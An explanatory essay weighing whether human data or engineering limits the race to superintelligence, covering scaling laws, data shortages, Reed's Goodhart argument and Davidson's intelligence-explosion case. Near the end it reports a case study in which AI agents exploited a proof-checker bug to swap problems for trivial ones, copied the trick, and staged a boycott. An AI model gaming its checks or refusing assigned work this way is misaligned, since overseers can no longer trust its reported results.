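# Is the race to superintelligence limited by engineering or by human data?

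## The question, and how models learn from human data

Large AI models learn mostly from text, recordings and demonstrations that people produced, and from people's judgments of which answers are good. Researchers disagree about what this dependence on people means for superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all kinds of thinking.

On one view, human data sets the limit. A bigger or better model learns more of what people have recorded, but eventually little remains to learn, so better models alone cannot produce superintelligence. On the opposing view, any shortage of human data is an engineering problem that engineers will find ways around. Capability will keep rising with more compute (the calculations used to train or run a model, counted in operations), better algorithms and training data that AI systems generate.

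*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a Transformer news article that draws on people from both camps, describes them as disagreeing far more about when AI will transform the world than about whether it will. One camp expects the transformation to start within months of AI automating its own research, and the other expects it to take perhaps five years, twenty, or longer. People also change their minds. The article presents the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as a sceptic who thinks AI will need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert demonstrations in every field. But by November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

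### Superintelligence and binding constraints

Some AI systems already beat every human at one thing. AlphaGo does it at the board game Go, and AlphaFold at predicting the shapes of proteins. The dispute is about systems with much broader abilities, and definitions differ in how much they require. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a very high standard. In virtually every domain, the system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A limit from human data is easier to believe in under that standard than under one that only requires AI to beat the best individuals.

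"Limit" here means a binding constraint, the input whose shortage currently holds back the result, so that adding more of the other inputs helps little. *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, a late 2023 essay from Understanding AI, gives the example of a physics student who reaches the frontier of her field after reading 20 textbooks. Reading another 180 would not give her a superhuman grasp of physics, because they contain very little that she doesn't know. Her understanding depends on both pages to read and discoveries to read about, and discoveries are the binding constraint, so more pages add almost nothing.

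That definition includes the word "currently" because the limiting factor can change. If physicists published a thousand major discoveries tomorrow, the student's reading time would become the limit. So even if human data limits AI today, it might not next year.

### What people supply at each stage of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human text. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training procedure adjusts the model after each batch of predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes most other AI methods as ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pretraining.

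The human data here is text, nearly all of which people wrote for some other purpose. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists the training mix for Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model: 55% web pages, 30% books, 10% news, 4% computer code and 1% Wikipedia. The model went through Wikipedia more than three times during training, but only about a fifth of the news collection. Even in 2022, then, its builders were repeating some of their most careful prose while they still had ordinary text they hadn't used.

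A pretrained model continues documents but doesn't reliably do a job when asked, so developers next train it to imitate worked examples, such as a question with a good answer or a task with the steps an expert took. The training barely changes, since the model still predicts tokens, but people now write the examples specifically for training, usually for pay. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and data-labelling companies such as Scale AI have moved from crowd workers to credentialed experts.

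The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training procedure adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. People supply the task and a way of scoring it, which together make up a training environment, but they no longer have to supply the answer. Transformer compares these environments to video games in which the model can play an enormous number of rounds. In chess, people can supply just the rules, as they did for DeepMind's AlphaZero, which mastered the game in four hours by playing against itself.

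Most work doesn't come with a rulebook. Some tasks are checkable, meaning that a program can score the result reliably, as with a formal proof or code that has good tests. Even then somebody has to pick the problem and write the tests. For an essay or a piece of advice, experts write rubrics (lists of what a good answer must contain), or people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer. All of this takes skill. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for AI developers, told Transformer that for one project, on attacks that smuggle instructions into a model's input, there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". (Red teamers are specialists in attacking a system to find its weaknesses.)

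Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, the training stages after pretraining have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, and even more. A count of the world's remaining text therefore leaves out a growing part of what people contribute.

### The scaling law of 2022

The idea that data limits AI got its best-known mathematical form from pretraining. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models, with sizes from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on anything from 5 billion to more than 400 billion tokens. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data:

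L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. It is calculated by taking minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A model with a loss of 2 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. This equivalent number of tokens is the model's perplexity, which equals e raised to the power of the loss.

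E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69. It reflects the unpredictability of human writing, since even the best reader cannot always guess the next word.

The term A/N^a is the penalty for having a finite model, where N is the number of parameters and the fitted values are A = 406.4 and a = 0.34. The term B/D^b is the matching penalty for finite training data, where D is the number of tokens and the fitted values are B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. Because the exponents are small, returns diminish steeply, and halving the data penalty takes about twelve times as much text.

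For Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives a penalty of 0.05 for finite size and 0.25 for finite data, so most of the avoidable error comes from limited data. The table shows the losses the formula predicts for Gopher, some variations on it, and Chinchilla.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
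| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 |
| Gopher, ten times larger | 2.8 trillion | 300 billion | 1.96 |
| Gopher, unlimited size | no limit | 300 billion | 1.94 |
| Gopher, ten times the text | 280 billion | 3 trillion | 1.87 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 |

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so making a model ten times larger takes the same compute as training it on ten times as much text. The extra text improves the model about four times as much. Data was the binding constraint on Gopher. Even an infinitely large version trained on Gopher's text would only roughly match Chinchilla, which is a quarter of the real Gopher's size. The two are so close that rounding in the exponents determines which comes out ahead.

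Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points higher than Gopher.

For a fixed compute budget, the best split is the one where a slightly larger model and slightly more text would help equally, which happens when a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. For Gopher, the left side is about 0.018 and the right side 0.070, so the model was far too large for the amount of text it was trained on. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of text to size hardly changes as budgets grow because the two exponents are nearly equal. The ratio is around 20 tokens per parameter, so a model twice as large needs twice as much text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and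 colleagues had recommended that developers use a tenfold increase in compute mostly to make the model larger, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the text. Under the newer law, both should grow about threefold.

This is the historical form of the human-data argument. A company can buy more chips, but it can't buy another internet's worth of human text, so when data becomes the limit depends on how much usable text is left. In practice, the amount of text used for training has grown even faster than the rule implies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Meta's smaller Llama 3 model, which was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter. The rule's figure of 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the compute needed for training, and a small model trained on far more text takes little compute to run afterwards.

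One reason not to read the law as a ceiling on AI is that its constants describe a particular recipe, on text that the model mostly sees once. Better algorithms or better text would change the constants, and Hoffmann and colleagues said that future methods should aim to improve the exponents. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined figures that OpenAI published for its own models, tested on code from its own codebase. In those figures, loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The trend doesn't show whether better data, better algorithms or more compute caused the faster fall, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining has already stalled.

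The other reason is that the loss measures how well a model predicts human text, not how well it performs tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. The loss, and perplexity, which is calculated from it, are also imperfect measures of correct prediction. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) contains a proof that the model with lower perplexity isn't always more accurate, because perplexity also depends on how confident each model is.

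In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured how quickly open-weight reasoning models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose when the loss of the underlying pretrained model stayed fixed. They rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models overall, with a confidence interval from 35% to 75%. So around half of the progress seems to have come from something other than better prediction of text. Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the closed models at the frontier. Pachocki puts more weight on prediction. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him calling progress on compression, which is mathematically equivalent to prediction, the main way that surprising new capabilities emerge. Ivanov's estimate is compatible with that view, since it still attributes about half of the progress to better prediction.

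### Quantity, quality and coverage

D in the formula measures only the number of tokens. A developer can have trillions of them and still lack the data it needs. Forethought, a research organisation, distinguishes three kinds of data shortage and credits the distinction to Herbie Bradley.

A shortage of quantity means the developer has the right kind of data, such as encyclopedia articles, but too little of it. A shortage of quality means the data shows the right skill at too low a level. For example, a collection might hold many hurried student answers to hard mathematics problems but few careful step-by-step solutions by experts. A shortage of coverage means the data doesn't show the skill at all. In Forethought's example, a model may have been trained on many finished financial spreadsheets but never on a record of an analyst building one.

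Shortages of quantity, quality and coverage need different remedies. Developers can ease a shortage of quantity by collecting more text or reusing what they have. They can raise quality by filtering out bad data and paying experts, but only up to the level of the best human work, which Forethought calls the "human-quality ceiling". Beyond that level, the AI or its developers must construct better examples, because nobody has any to sell. Improving coverage requires someone to record the missing activity or build an environment in which a model can practise it. The scaling law does not account for quality or coverage, and much of the argument in 2026 is about them.

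### Human data and human labour

People often confuse two claims, both called "the human bottleneck". One is that human data limits what AI can do. The other is that human labour limits the pace of AI research, because people still have to choose the experiments, interpret the results and decide what to build next.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes the labour claim. He expects AI to take over the tasks people understand well enough to specify, while humans keep the work in between, which is hard to formalise but still essential. His claim doesn't depend on training data running out. Genewein and colleagues also separate the issues, listing a "data wall" and research getting harder as a field matures as different obstacles to superintelligence. The remedies for the data wall are synthetic data (training data that an AI model produces), simulation and self-play, while the remedy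 for harder research is more capable AI researchers.

Either claim could be true without the other. A company might have all the data it could use and still wait on a few senior researchers to decide what to try. Or AI might run the whole research process unaided and still know little about operating a chip factory, because nobody recorded how the operators do it.

Shortages of data and labour can overlap. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued to Transformer that AI research itself consists of skills that take real-world experience to learn, such as designing experiments and judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Much of that knowledge is in people's heads. If he is right, missing data is one reason AI research still needs human labour. McIntyre's red teamers also involve both constraints, since they are scarce workers who produce training data. The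 constraint is data if a good enough record of the experts' work would end the shortage, and labour if the experts would still have to be there for the next decision.

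## The case that human data sets the limit

People who think human data will hold AI back give different reasons, any of which could be right even if the others are wrong. Some say that a system that learns by imitating people has nothing better than people to learn from. Others say that AI can't practise most jobs because nobody has recorded how people do them. Still others argue that past progress came mainly from more and better data, which would mean that progress slows wherever data runs short.

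### The imitation ceiling

The simplest argument concerns what human material can teach:

1. AI models learn from what people have produced and from people's judgments of the models' answers.
2. This material contains only what people already know or can recognise as good.
3. Superintelligence requires learning things that nobody knows yet.
4. So human material alone can't produce superintelligence, however large the model.

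According to this argument, teaching a model everything people know might be enough for AI to reach human level. To get further, a system needs exploration, meaning that it tries strategies nobody showed it, and ground-truth feedback, meaning that it can find out whether a strategy works without relying on anyone's opinion. AlphaZero had both, because it could try any legal move and the rules of chess determined who won. AlphaFold's feedback came from protein structures that laboratories had measured.

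The second premise covers human judgments as well as text. When human judges score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, the model can try answers that no person would write. But if an answer is better than the judges can recognise, they will mark it down and training will steer the model away from it, so exploration helps only as far as the scores are reliable.

In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei describes something similar in his own career. He tried to copy successful colleagues and realised that he would never fully match them, because they were using strengths he didn't have. One colleague's risky experiments worked better than his partly because the colleague had built the codebase. Wei concluded that "beating the teacher requires walking your own path", and he focused on things he enjoyed more than most researchers do, such as reading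 large amounts of data.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that human material contains only what people know. Two papers in distant fields may together imply a result that neither author thought of, and a model that has learned from both could find it. A model that only matched the best specialist in every field would also have a range of expertise that no person has ever had. It still wouldn't be superintelligent, because it would have to greatly exceed those specialists. The limit depends on how much a model can gain by combining what different people know.

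AI's recent success in mathematics is also consistent with the argument. Patel recounts that in the autumn of 2026 an AI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in the field. Proofs can be checked, so mathematics supplies the ground truth that, according to this argument, AI needs.

### Missing practice

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, starts from practice instead of imitation. His target is a popular forecast in which AI learns to do AI research without people, and superintelligence follows within a year or so, from inside a data centre. Reed thinks automated research won't be enough. His argument goes roughly like this:

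1. An AI system can't get good at most things without practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things.
3. Better sample efficiency (needing less data to learn a skill) won't fix this, because in most cases the relevant data doesn't exist at all.
4. Simulations and synthetic data won't fix it either. Automated researchers can't judge success at tasks they don't yet understand, and some of the data comes into existence only when people in a market make choices.
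5. So for most work outside coding, the data will come only from using AI throughout the economy.
6. Therefore automating AI research won't quickly produce superintelligence.

His evidence for the first premise is how uneven AI models are. He points out that a model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to practising law, and still lose at tic-tac-toe. This unevenness makes sense if models get good at whatever their training lets them practise, but would be strange if they had a single general ability that rose with each version. Reed also says that companies now seem to add skills one at a time. At Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, one engineer spends a week making an environment to fix one failure in a leading model.

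Much of the argument depends on the premise that practice at one task doesn't carry over well to others, and Reed concedes that he may be wrong about it. If practice did carry over well, models wouldn't need to practise each task. He thinks AI companies would have demonstrated such transfer by now, after well over a year of heavy investment in reinforcement learning. But the piecemeal work at Mechanize is only weak evidence against it. A week of an engineer's time is cheap for an AI company, so it would pay for the fix even if its models generalised fairly well.

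The second premise is that most jobs are recorded in writing only as description, commentary and advice. Programming is an exception because code is text, so programmers leave a record of the work itself. Reed compares training a model on writing about work to training AlphaZero on chess commentary without any games. His example is the strategy game Dominion. There is plenty of advice about it online, and Claude writes about the game persuasively but isn't a great player. Its training rewarded advice for looking good rather than for winning games.

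To show how much the missing records matter, Reed asks how well AI would code if the internet had never existed. He guesses that making up for its absence would take tens of billions of hours of human labour. Ten billion hours is about five million people working full-time for a year. He says most tasks are now in the position coding would be in without the internet.

This is why he thinks better sample efficiency doesn't address the problem. A learner that gets a thousand times as much out of each example still gets nothing if there are no examples. That is true, but few tasks have no data at all, since a learner can get something from advice and some skill from related tasks. If there is even a little data, a thousandfold improvement could matter enormously.

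Sometimes the data exists but the AI companies don't have it, and a contract with whoever holds it could end the shortage. Reed is fairly confident that no AI company could tell from its own data which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. But Ukraine has a great deal of experience with drones, and he cites it as a data holder that is already using its bargaining power.

### Goodhart's law, and why simulation might fail

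If real practice is scarce, an AI company could try to simulate it. Reed's first doubt about this rests on Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For example, if a hospital rewards surgeons for low death rates, some may turn away the sickest patients, which lowers the death rate without improving the surgery.

Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix problems in real software projects. Suppose a model passes 60 tasks out of 100, and maintainers would accept 32 of its solutions. The next model passes 75, but maintainers would reject all 15 of the extra solutions. Someone who sees only the scores will think the new model is better because its score is a quarter higher, even though it is no more useful.

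If automated researchers, cut off from the world, did this for every skill, they would have only a simulated election to test whether a new algorithm had made the next model better at, say, winning a presidential election. Reed calls the result a "Goodhart Singularity" ("singularity" is an old name for runaway technological progress). The models would seem to be approaching superintelligence, but their high scores wouldn't carry over to the outside world.

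Goodhart's law shows that AI developers need some contact with real results, but not how much. With SWE-bench, they could correct the grader by asking maintainers to review a sample of solutions, which might take a few hundred reviews. Checking whether a model can run a company well for ten years would take far longer. Reed also makes an exception for coding, because AI companies use their own coding tools and see every day whether they work.

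Reed's other doubt would apply even to a perfectly intelligent simulator. Whether a product is good depends partly on what millions of people choose when they see it, and until they choose, there is nothing to record. Reed associates this point with the economist Friedrich Hayek, though he notes that Ludwig von Mises made it first, and he says he isn't sure he fully understands it. His example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and about five minutes into the game his plans have almost no bearing on what the other players are doing.

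This argument seems most convincing for selling, politics and war, where success depends on how other people react. It applies less to curing Alzheimer's disease, which Reed also thinks isolated AI systems won't manage. That work mostly lacks experimental results, which come from biology rather than from anyone's preferences. Even in markets, human founders can't know before launch whether customers will buy, so an AI that also had to launch to find out would be no worse off, and it might learn more from each attempt.

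Reed also considers whether automated researchers could get around the problem by building a system that learns so quickly on the job that it needs almost no preparation. He doubts that they could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test it on, which evolution had. Forethought rejects this reasoning, arguing that learning methods transfer between fields much better than trained models do.

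Reed expects superintelligence eventually, and he thinks it almost certain that the world won't look normal in 50 years. His claim is about how we get there and how fast. He gave Transformer the hypothetical example of every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He suspects that it would take months to gather enough data to begin, that the first round of training wouldn't work, and that learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still. Enough delays like these could lengthen the transition by several years.

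AI companies could collect human data faster by becoming employers. Reed suggests that Anthropic could build factories and pay the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. That would be expensive, and the pace of factory work would still limit how quickly the data came in.

### Has progress come mainly from data?

The remaining argument is that AI has improved mainly because developers gave models broader and better data, and spent compute on producing it. Patel made this argument in June 2026 in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He wasn't sure that models had become much better at learning from a given amount of data. By his estimate, a leading model trains on nearly a million times as much language as a person encounters before adulthood.

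Patel sees reinforcement learning as another way of making data, in which the model produces its own attempts and the developer spends compute to find good ones for it to learn from. This works only if the model already succeeds sometimes.

If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Patel says a common training method has the model make hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. With a thousand attempts, a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries will almost certainly produce several good examples, while one that succeeds once in a million tries has about a 0.1% chance of producing any. So developers first pay experts for demonstrations, which raise p enough for the model to learn from its own attempts.

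These demonstrations can be very specific. Patel points to job listings from Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply expert data. They include jobs for people who can turn old files into polished Word documents, and for lawyers who can write realistic reviews of company mergers. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and scoring rubrics and explain their reasoning. A human student would need far less teaching to learn to format a document.

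Patel's other evidence is how quickly weaker developers catch up. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Patel reasons that competitors can train on a leading model's answers but can't copy its architecture or training tricks that way, so catching up should be harder if those tricks were behind most of the progress.

Fast catch-up by competitors is weak evidence that human data sets the limit. Suppose a company invents a much better training method and its model starts giving better answers. A competitor who trains on those answers gets some of the benefit without learning the method. Fast catch-up shows that answers are a good way to pass on capability, but it doesn't show how the leader got that capability. Employees also change jobs and take ideas with them, which helps competitors catch up.

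Even if Patel was right about past progress, it doesn't follow that human data limits future progress. He pointed out that inefficient learning can still be profitable. A company trains a model once and then uses it in billions of conversations, so it can afford to spend enormous amounts on teaching it common tasks. Inefficient learning becomes a problem when the work regularly involves unfamiliar problems. He put software engineering in that group and said he would bet that overall demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026. He later changed his mind about superintelligence, but that doesn't affect his claim about past progress.

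### Newport's different objection

The computer scientist Cal Newport also doubts that current methods lead to superintelligence, but he doesn't blame a lack of data. After several Anthropic employees said publicly in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, Newport (2026) replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI can't build superintelligence. He wrote that nobody knows how to build it or whether it is possible. If it is, he argued, it is still "many, many key technical innovations away", and scaling up language models won't be nearly enough.

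Newport had given his reason a day earlier in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, where he wrote that language models are "more jagged and limited" than OpenAI's press releases might lead people to think. Reed starts from the same unevenness, but he thinks the gaps are where training data is missing, so the right data would fill them. Newport thinks the gaps reflect the limits of language models themselves. On his view, even unlimited data wouldn't be enough, so human data isn't the binding constraint.

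Newport also rejects the idea that AI will supply the missing inventions by improving itself. His late 2025 essay *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* compared people who worry about controlling superintelligence to someone who lectures on fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus* but can't explain how to clone one. He argued partly that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond basic demonstrations, which is now badly out of date. According to Anthropic figures that Patel cites, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Newport's newer essays rely less on what coding models can't do, but they don't say which inventions are missing, so his claim is hard to test.

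### What each argument predicts

AI that surpasses people in mathematics or coding would do little to settle the question, because nearly everyone on the human-data side allows for it. The predictions below concern results that would be more informative. Not all of them come from the people who made the arguments, but they follow fairly directly from those arguments.

| Argument | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
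|---|---|---|
| Imitation ceiling | Models greatly exceed the best people only where they can explore and get ground-truth feedback | A model trained only on human work greatly exceeds the best of that work |
| Reed on missing practice | Outside coding, skills improve as companies deploy AI and gain access to records; test scores rise faster than real results | A model developed on digital tasks soon excels at unrecorded work after very little real practice |
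| Progress comes mainly from data | New skills keep requiring many demonstrations or environments; better algorithms add little when the data stays the same | Models need far less data than before to learn the same skill |
| Newport on missing inventions | Large gaps remain even where language models have plenty of relevant data and practice | The gaps close as developers add data and compute, without a new kind of system |

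Reed's argument depends mostly on timing. If AI takes over AI research and systems that surpass the best people at most kinds of work follow within months, he is wrong, even if those systems needed some real-world data. If this takes several years and AI spreads through one industry after another as companies collect data there, he is largely right.

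## The case that it is an engineering race

People who expect superintelligence anyway mostly accept that AI has already used much of the best human material. They just don't think this will matter for long. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI has become more capable as developers added compute, improved algorithms, and gathered more and better data.
2. Compute can stand in for human data. A model can use it to practise, search for better answers and run simulations, and developers can train the next model on the results.
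3. Whenever one method stopped paying off, researchers found another.
4. AI now does a growing share of that research.
5. So a shortage of human data may slow progress, but it won't stop AI from reaching superintelligence.

A recent example supports the third premise. In 2025 good web text was running short, which would have slowed progress, but according to Forethought new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the pace. This is good evidence that researchers can overcome the kinds of obstacles they have met so far. It is weaker evidence about jobs that leave no records and whose success can't be judged quickly, because AI companies have much less experience with them.

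### Learning from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) is by David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Like the human-data camp, they think that imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important subjects, and that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model. They argue that AI therefore needs to learn from its own experience, meaning the data an agent generates by acting and seeing what happens. This data improves along with the agent, since a stronger agent can attempt harder things, whereas an agent soon learns all it can from a fixed method of generating synthetic data.

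Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It began with about 100,000 human-written proofs, then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs. AlphaProof became the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Where no proof checker exists, Silver and Sutton want to reward an AI system for the consequences of its actions. For example, a system that invents cake recipes would be rewarded according to how the cakes taste to people who eat them, because experts who only read the recipes would give it no credit for a cake better than they can imagine. Other possible signals include profit, exam results and error rates. A user might ask for help getting fitter, and the system would translate that into measurements such as heart rate and sleep. If it chose the wrong measurements, the user's dissatisfaction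 would correct it, so a little human data could guide a lot of learning.

This is a better answer to the imitation ceiling than to Reed's argument about missing practice, because some of these signals take a long time to arrive. Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding a science agent based on measured carbon dioxide levels, but it could take years to find out whether one of its ideas had worked, and more compute wouldn't make the atmosphere respond faster. Reed also thinks AI has to learn from practice in the real world, so he could accept nearly everything in their essay and still expect a slow transition.

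Silver and Sutton also concede that reinforcement learning mastered board games, video games and the cooling of data centres, but didn't get from simulations with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards. Models trained on human text could do a far wider range of tasks, so researchers largely set learning from experience aside. This is awkward for the third premise, because the new method that overcame the limit was training on human data. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to combine the breadth of language models with AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself.

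### DeepMind's seven bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues consider a wider range of obstacles, listing seven possible bottlenecks and what might counteract each one. They leave open how serious any of these will be. They also describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: more scaling, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of AI agents working together, and AI that improves AI.

| Possible bottleneck | What might go wrong | What might counteract it |
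|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Developers run out of good enough data | Data from simulation and practice; algorithms that need less data |
| Money and natural resources | Spending on chips, energy and sites can't keep growing | Revenue from AI; better efficiency; large-scale construction |
| Limits of neural networks | Large pretrained networks can't reach human level, even with additions | New methods, which AI may help to find |
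| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | More capable and more efficient AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | Models recombine human concepts but can't form new ones | Large groups of AI systems; learning by interacting with the world |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can score general ability above human level quickly and reliably | AI that builds tests and assists human judges |
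| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public anger lead to limits on AI | Economic and military competition |

Developers could get past the data wall by turning compute into training data, as AlphaZero did. AlphaZero's network proposes promising moves, a search through possible continuations finds better ones, and training teaches the network to propose those straight away. The next search then starts from a stronger network. Similarly, a language model could work on a problem for a long time, and developers could then train its successor to give the improved answer quickly. Simply training models on their own output can make them worse, so the extra compute has to improve the answers. Genewein and colleagues think that if it does, a shortage of data could slow progress without blocking it.

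Compute may not easily get AI past the abstraction barrier. Genewein and colleagues consider a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only science from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. But no single person in 1650 could have done that either. The example suggests that new concepts require observation and experiment, which would limit AI to the speed of experiments. It doesn't show that AI is worse than people at forming new concepts.

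Even if no single model surpassed human level, millions of copies running much faster than people might still outperform any human organisation. It is unclear how much each extra copy would add, because groups benefit partly from having members who know different things, and copies of one model would know much the same things.

The evaluation problem matters for manufactured data because a model that practises against a faulty score learns the score's faults. Even formal proof, the standard example of a checkable task, is only as reliable as the checking software. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

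### Davidson's argument

The most detailed reply to the human-data case is Forethought's paper on data bottlenecks, by Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow there. He is concerned with a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software, the better software speeds up the next improvement, and progress accelerates without more chips. His argument can be set out like this:

1. At some point, AI will be about as good at AI research as a company's human researchers.
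2. AI will then improve AI software at an accelerating pace inside data centres.
3. One of the improvements will be a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does.
4. It will work on real jobs even though AI developed it mostly on digital tasks.
5. AI companies can collect the examples it needs within months.
6. So after a software intelligence explosion, missing data won't stop AI from soon doing most work.

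The fourth premise depends on the difference between a trained network and the learning algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can master Go by training from scratch. Similarly, a physicist can't practise medicine, although the same brain could have learned either subject. Davidson accepts that trained networks transfer badly, but he thinks this doesn't matter because the explosion would produce a better way of training new ones.

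AI could look for a learning algorithm that transfers by developing it on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, and testing it on very different ones. Davidson's examples include World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and complicated government IT systems. AI would add a few real-world tasks and keep revising the algorithm until it worked on tasks not used to design it.

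He isn't sure that more efficient training from scratch would be enough to match people, since it is unclear how much language models' sample efficiency has improved. But he thinks a model might instead learn on the job by building up ideas in its working memory, or that AI might expand a small amount of real data into a large amount of useful synthetic data.

Companies may refuse to share records of their work, because those records help them beat competitors. Davidson suggests that AI companies could pay more than that advantage is worth, perhaps in their own shares, or train a model that only the company supplying the data may use. He concedes that owners may still refuse and that employees may resist training their replacements. But once one firm in a competitive industry agreed, the others would find it hard to refuse. He guesses that AI would learn to do most of the work in such industries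 within a year of the explosion.

### Two delays, and a larger concession

Davidson does expect human data to slow the explosion itself. One delay comes at the human-quality ceiling, the level of the best human work. Below it, developers can train a model by having it rebuild complex software that people wrote. But to train a model to write better software than any that exists, AI must invent exercises and ways to score them, or think for a long time to produce each excellent demonstration. Reinforcement learning already produces some data above the ceiling, so Davidson expects progress to slow there but not stop.

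He calls the other delay a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs written by people. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. AI could write a paper about its invention and add it to the next model's training data, but a model with poor sample efficiency won't learn much from one paper. Davidson compares this to general relativity, which physicists understand far better now than Einstein did in 1917. So even if AI matches human researchers on existing techniques, it could fall behind them on the ones it invents.

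AI could make up for the lack of data about a new technique by writing a large and varied body of material about it, or by getting better at learning from little data. Both take effort that would otherwise go into further progress. A company could also avoid unfamiliar techniques, but then it would miss some of the best ones. Davidson would be surprised if these delays more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

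He concedes more on the first premise, because he thinks a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. There is plenty of data about coding but much less that shows good research taste, such as knowing which experiments are worth running. If reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of the job. Davidson also admits that forecasts of an explosion, including his own, extrapolate past algorithmic progress, much of which may have come from better data. If improving data gets harder above the human ceiling, those forecasts are too fast.

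### Do learning algorithms transfer?

AlphaZero is weaker evidence than Davidson needs. Chess and Go both have exact rules and a clear result, and a computer can easily play millions of games. AlphaZero's success at both shows that one algorithm can learn different games under these favourable conditions. Most jobs don't offer them, and Silver and Sutton concede that agents of this kind didn't advance to open-ended problems.

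The transformer is a better example. Its inventors built it to beat the best translation systems, as Patel (2026) points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, and it also turned out to be good at predicting ordinary text and generating images. Davidson adds audio and robot control. But developers still had to supply a great many examples in each of these fields. Davidson's argument requires an algorithm whose efficiency transfers, so that if it can learn accounting software from a few recordings, it can learn nursing from a few too. Neither the transformer nor AlphaZero shows that such an algorithm is possible.

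Human learning does transfer to new fields. Evolution shaped it for hunting on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory. Davidson notes that evolution did not select for this transfer, whereas AI companies could measure transfer and aim for it. Reed would answer that evolution shaped human learning through a varied set of real problems. Famous algorithms are also a poor guide to how often transfer happens, because algorithms become famous when they transfer. Many others probably worked in one field and failed in the next.

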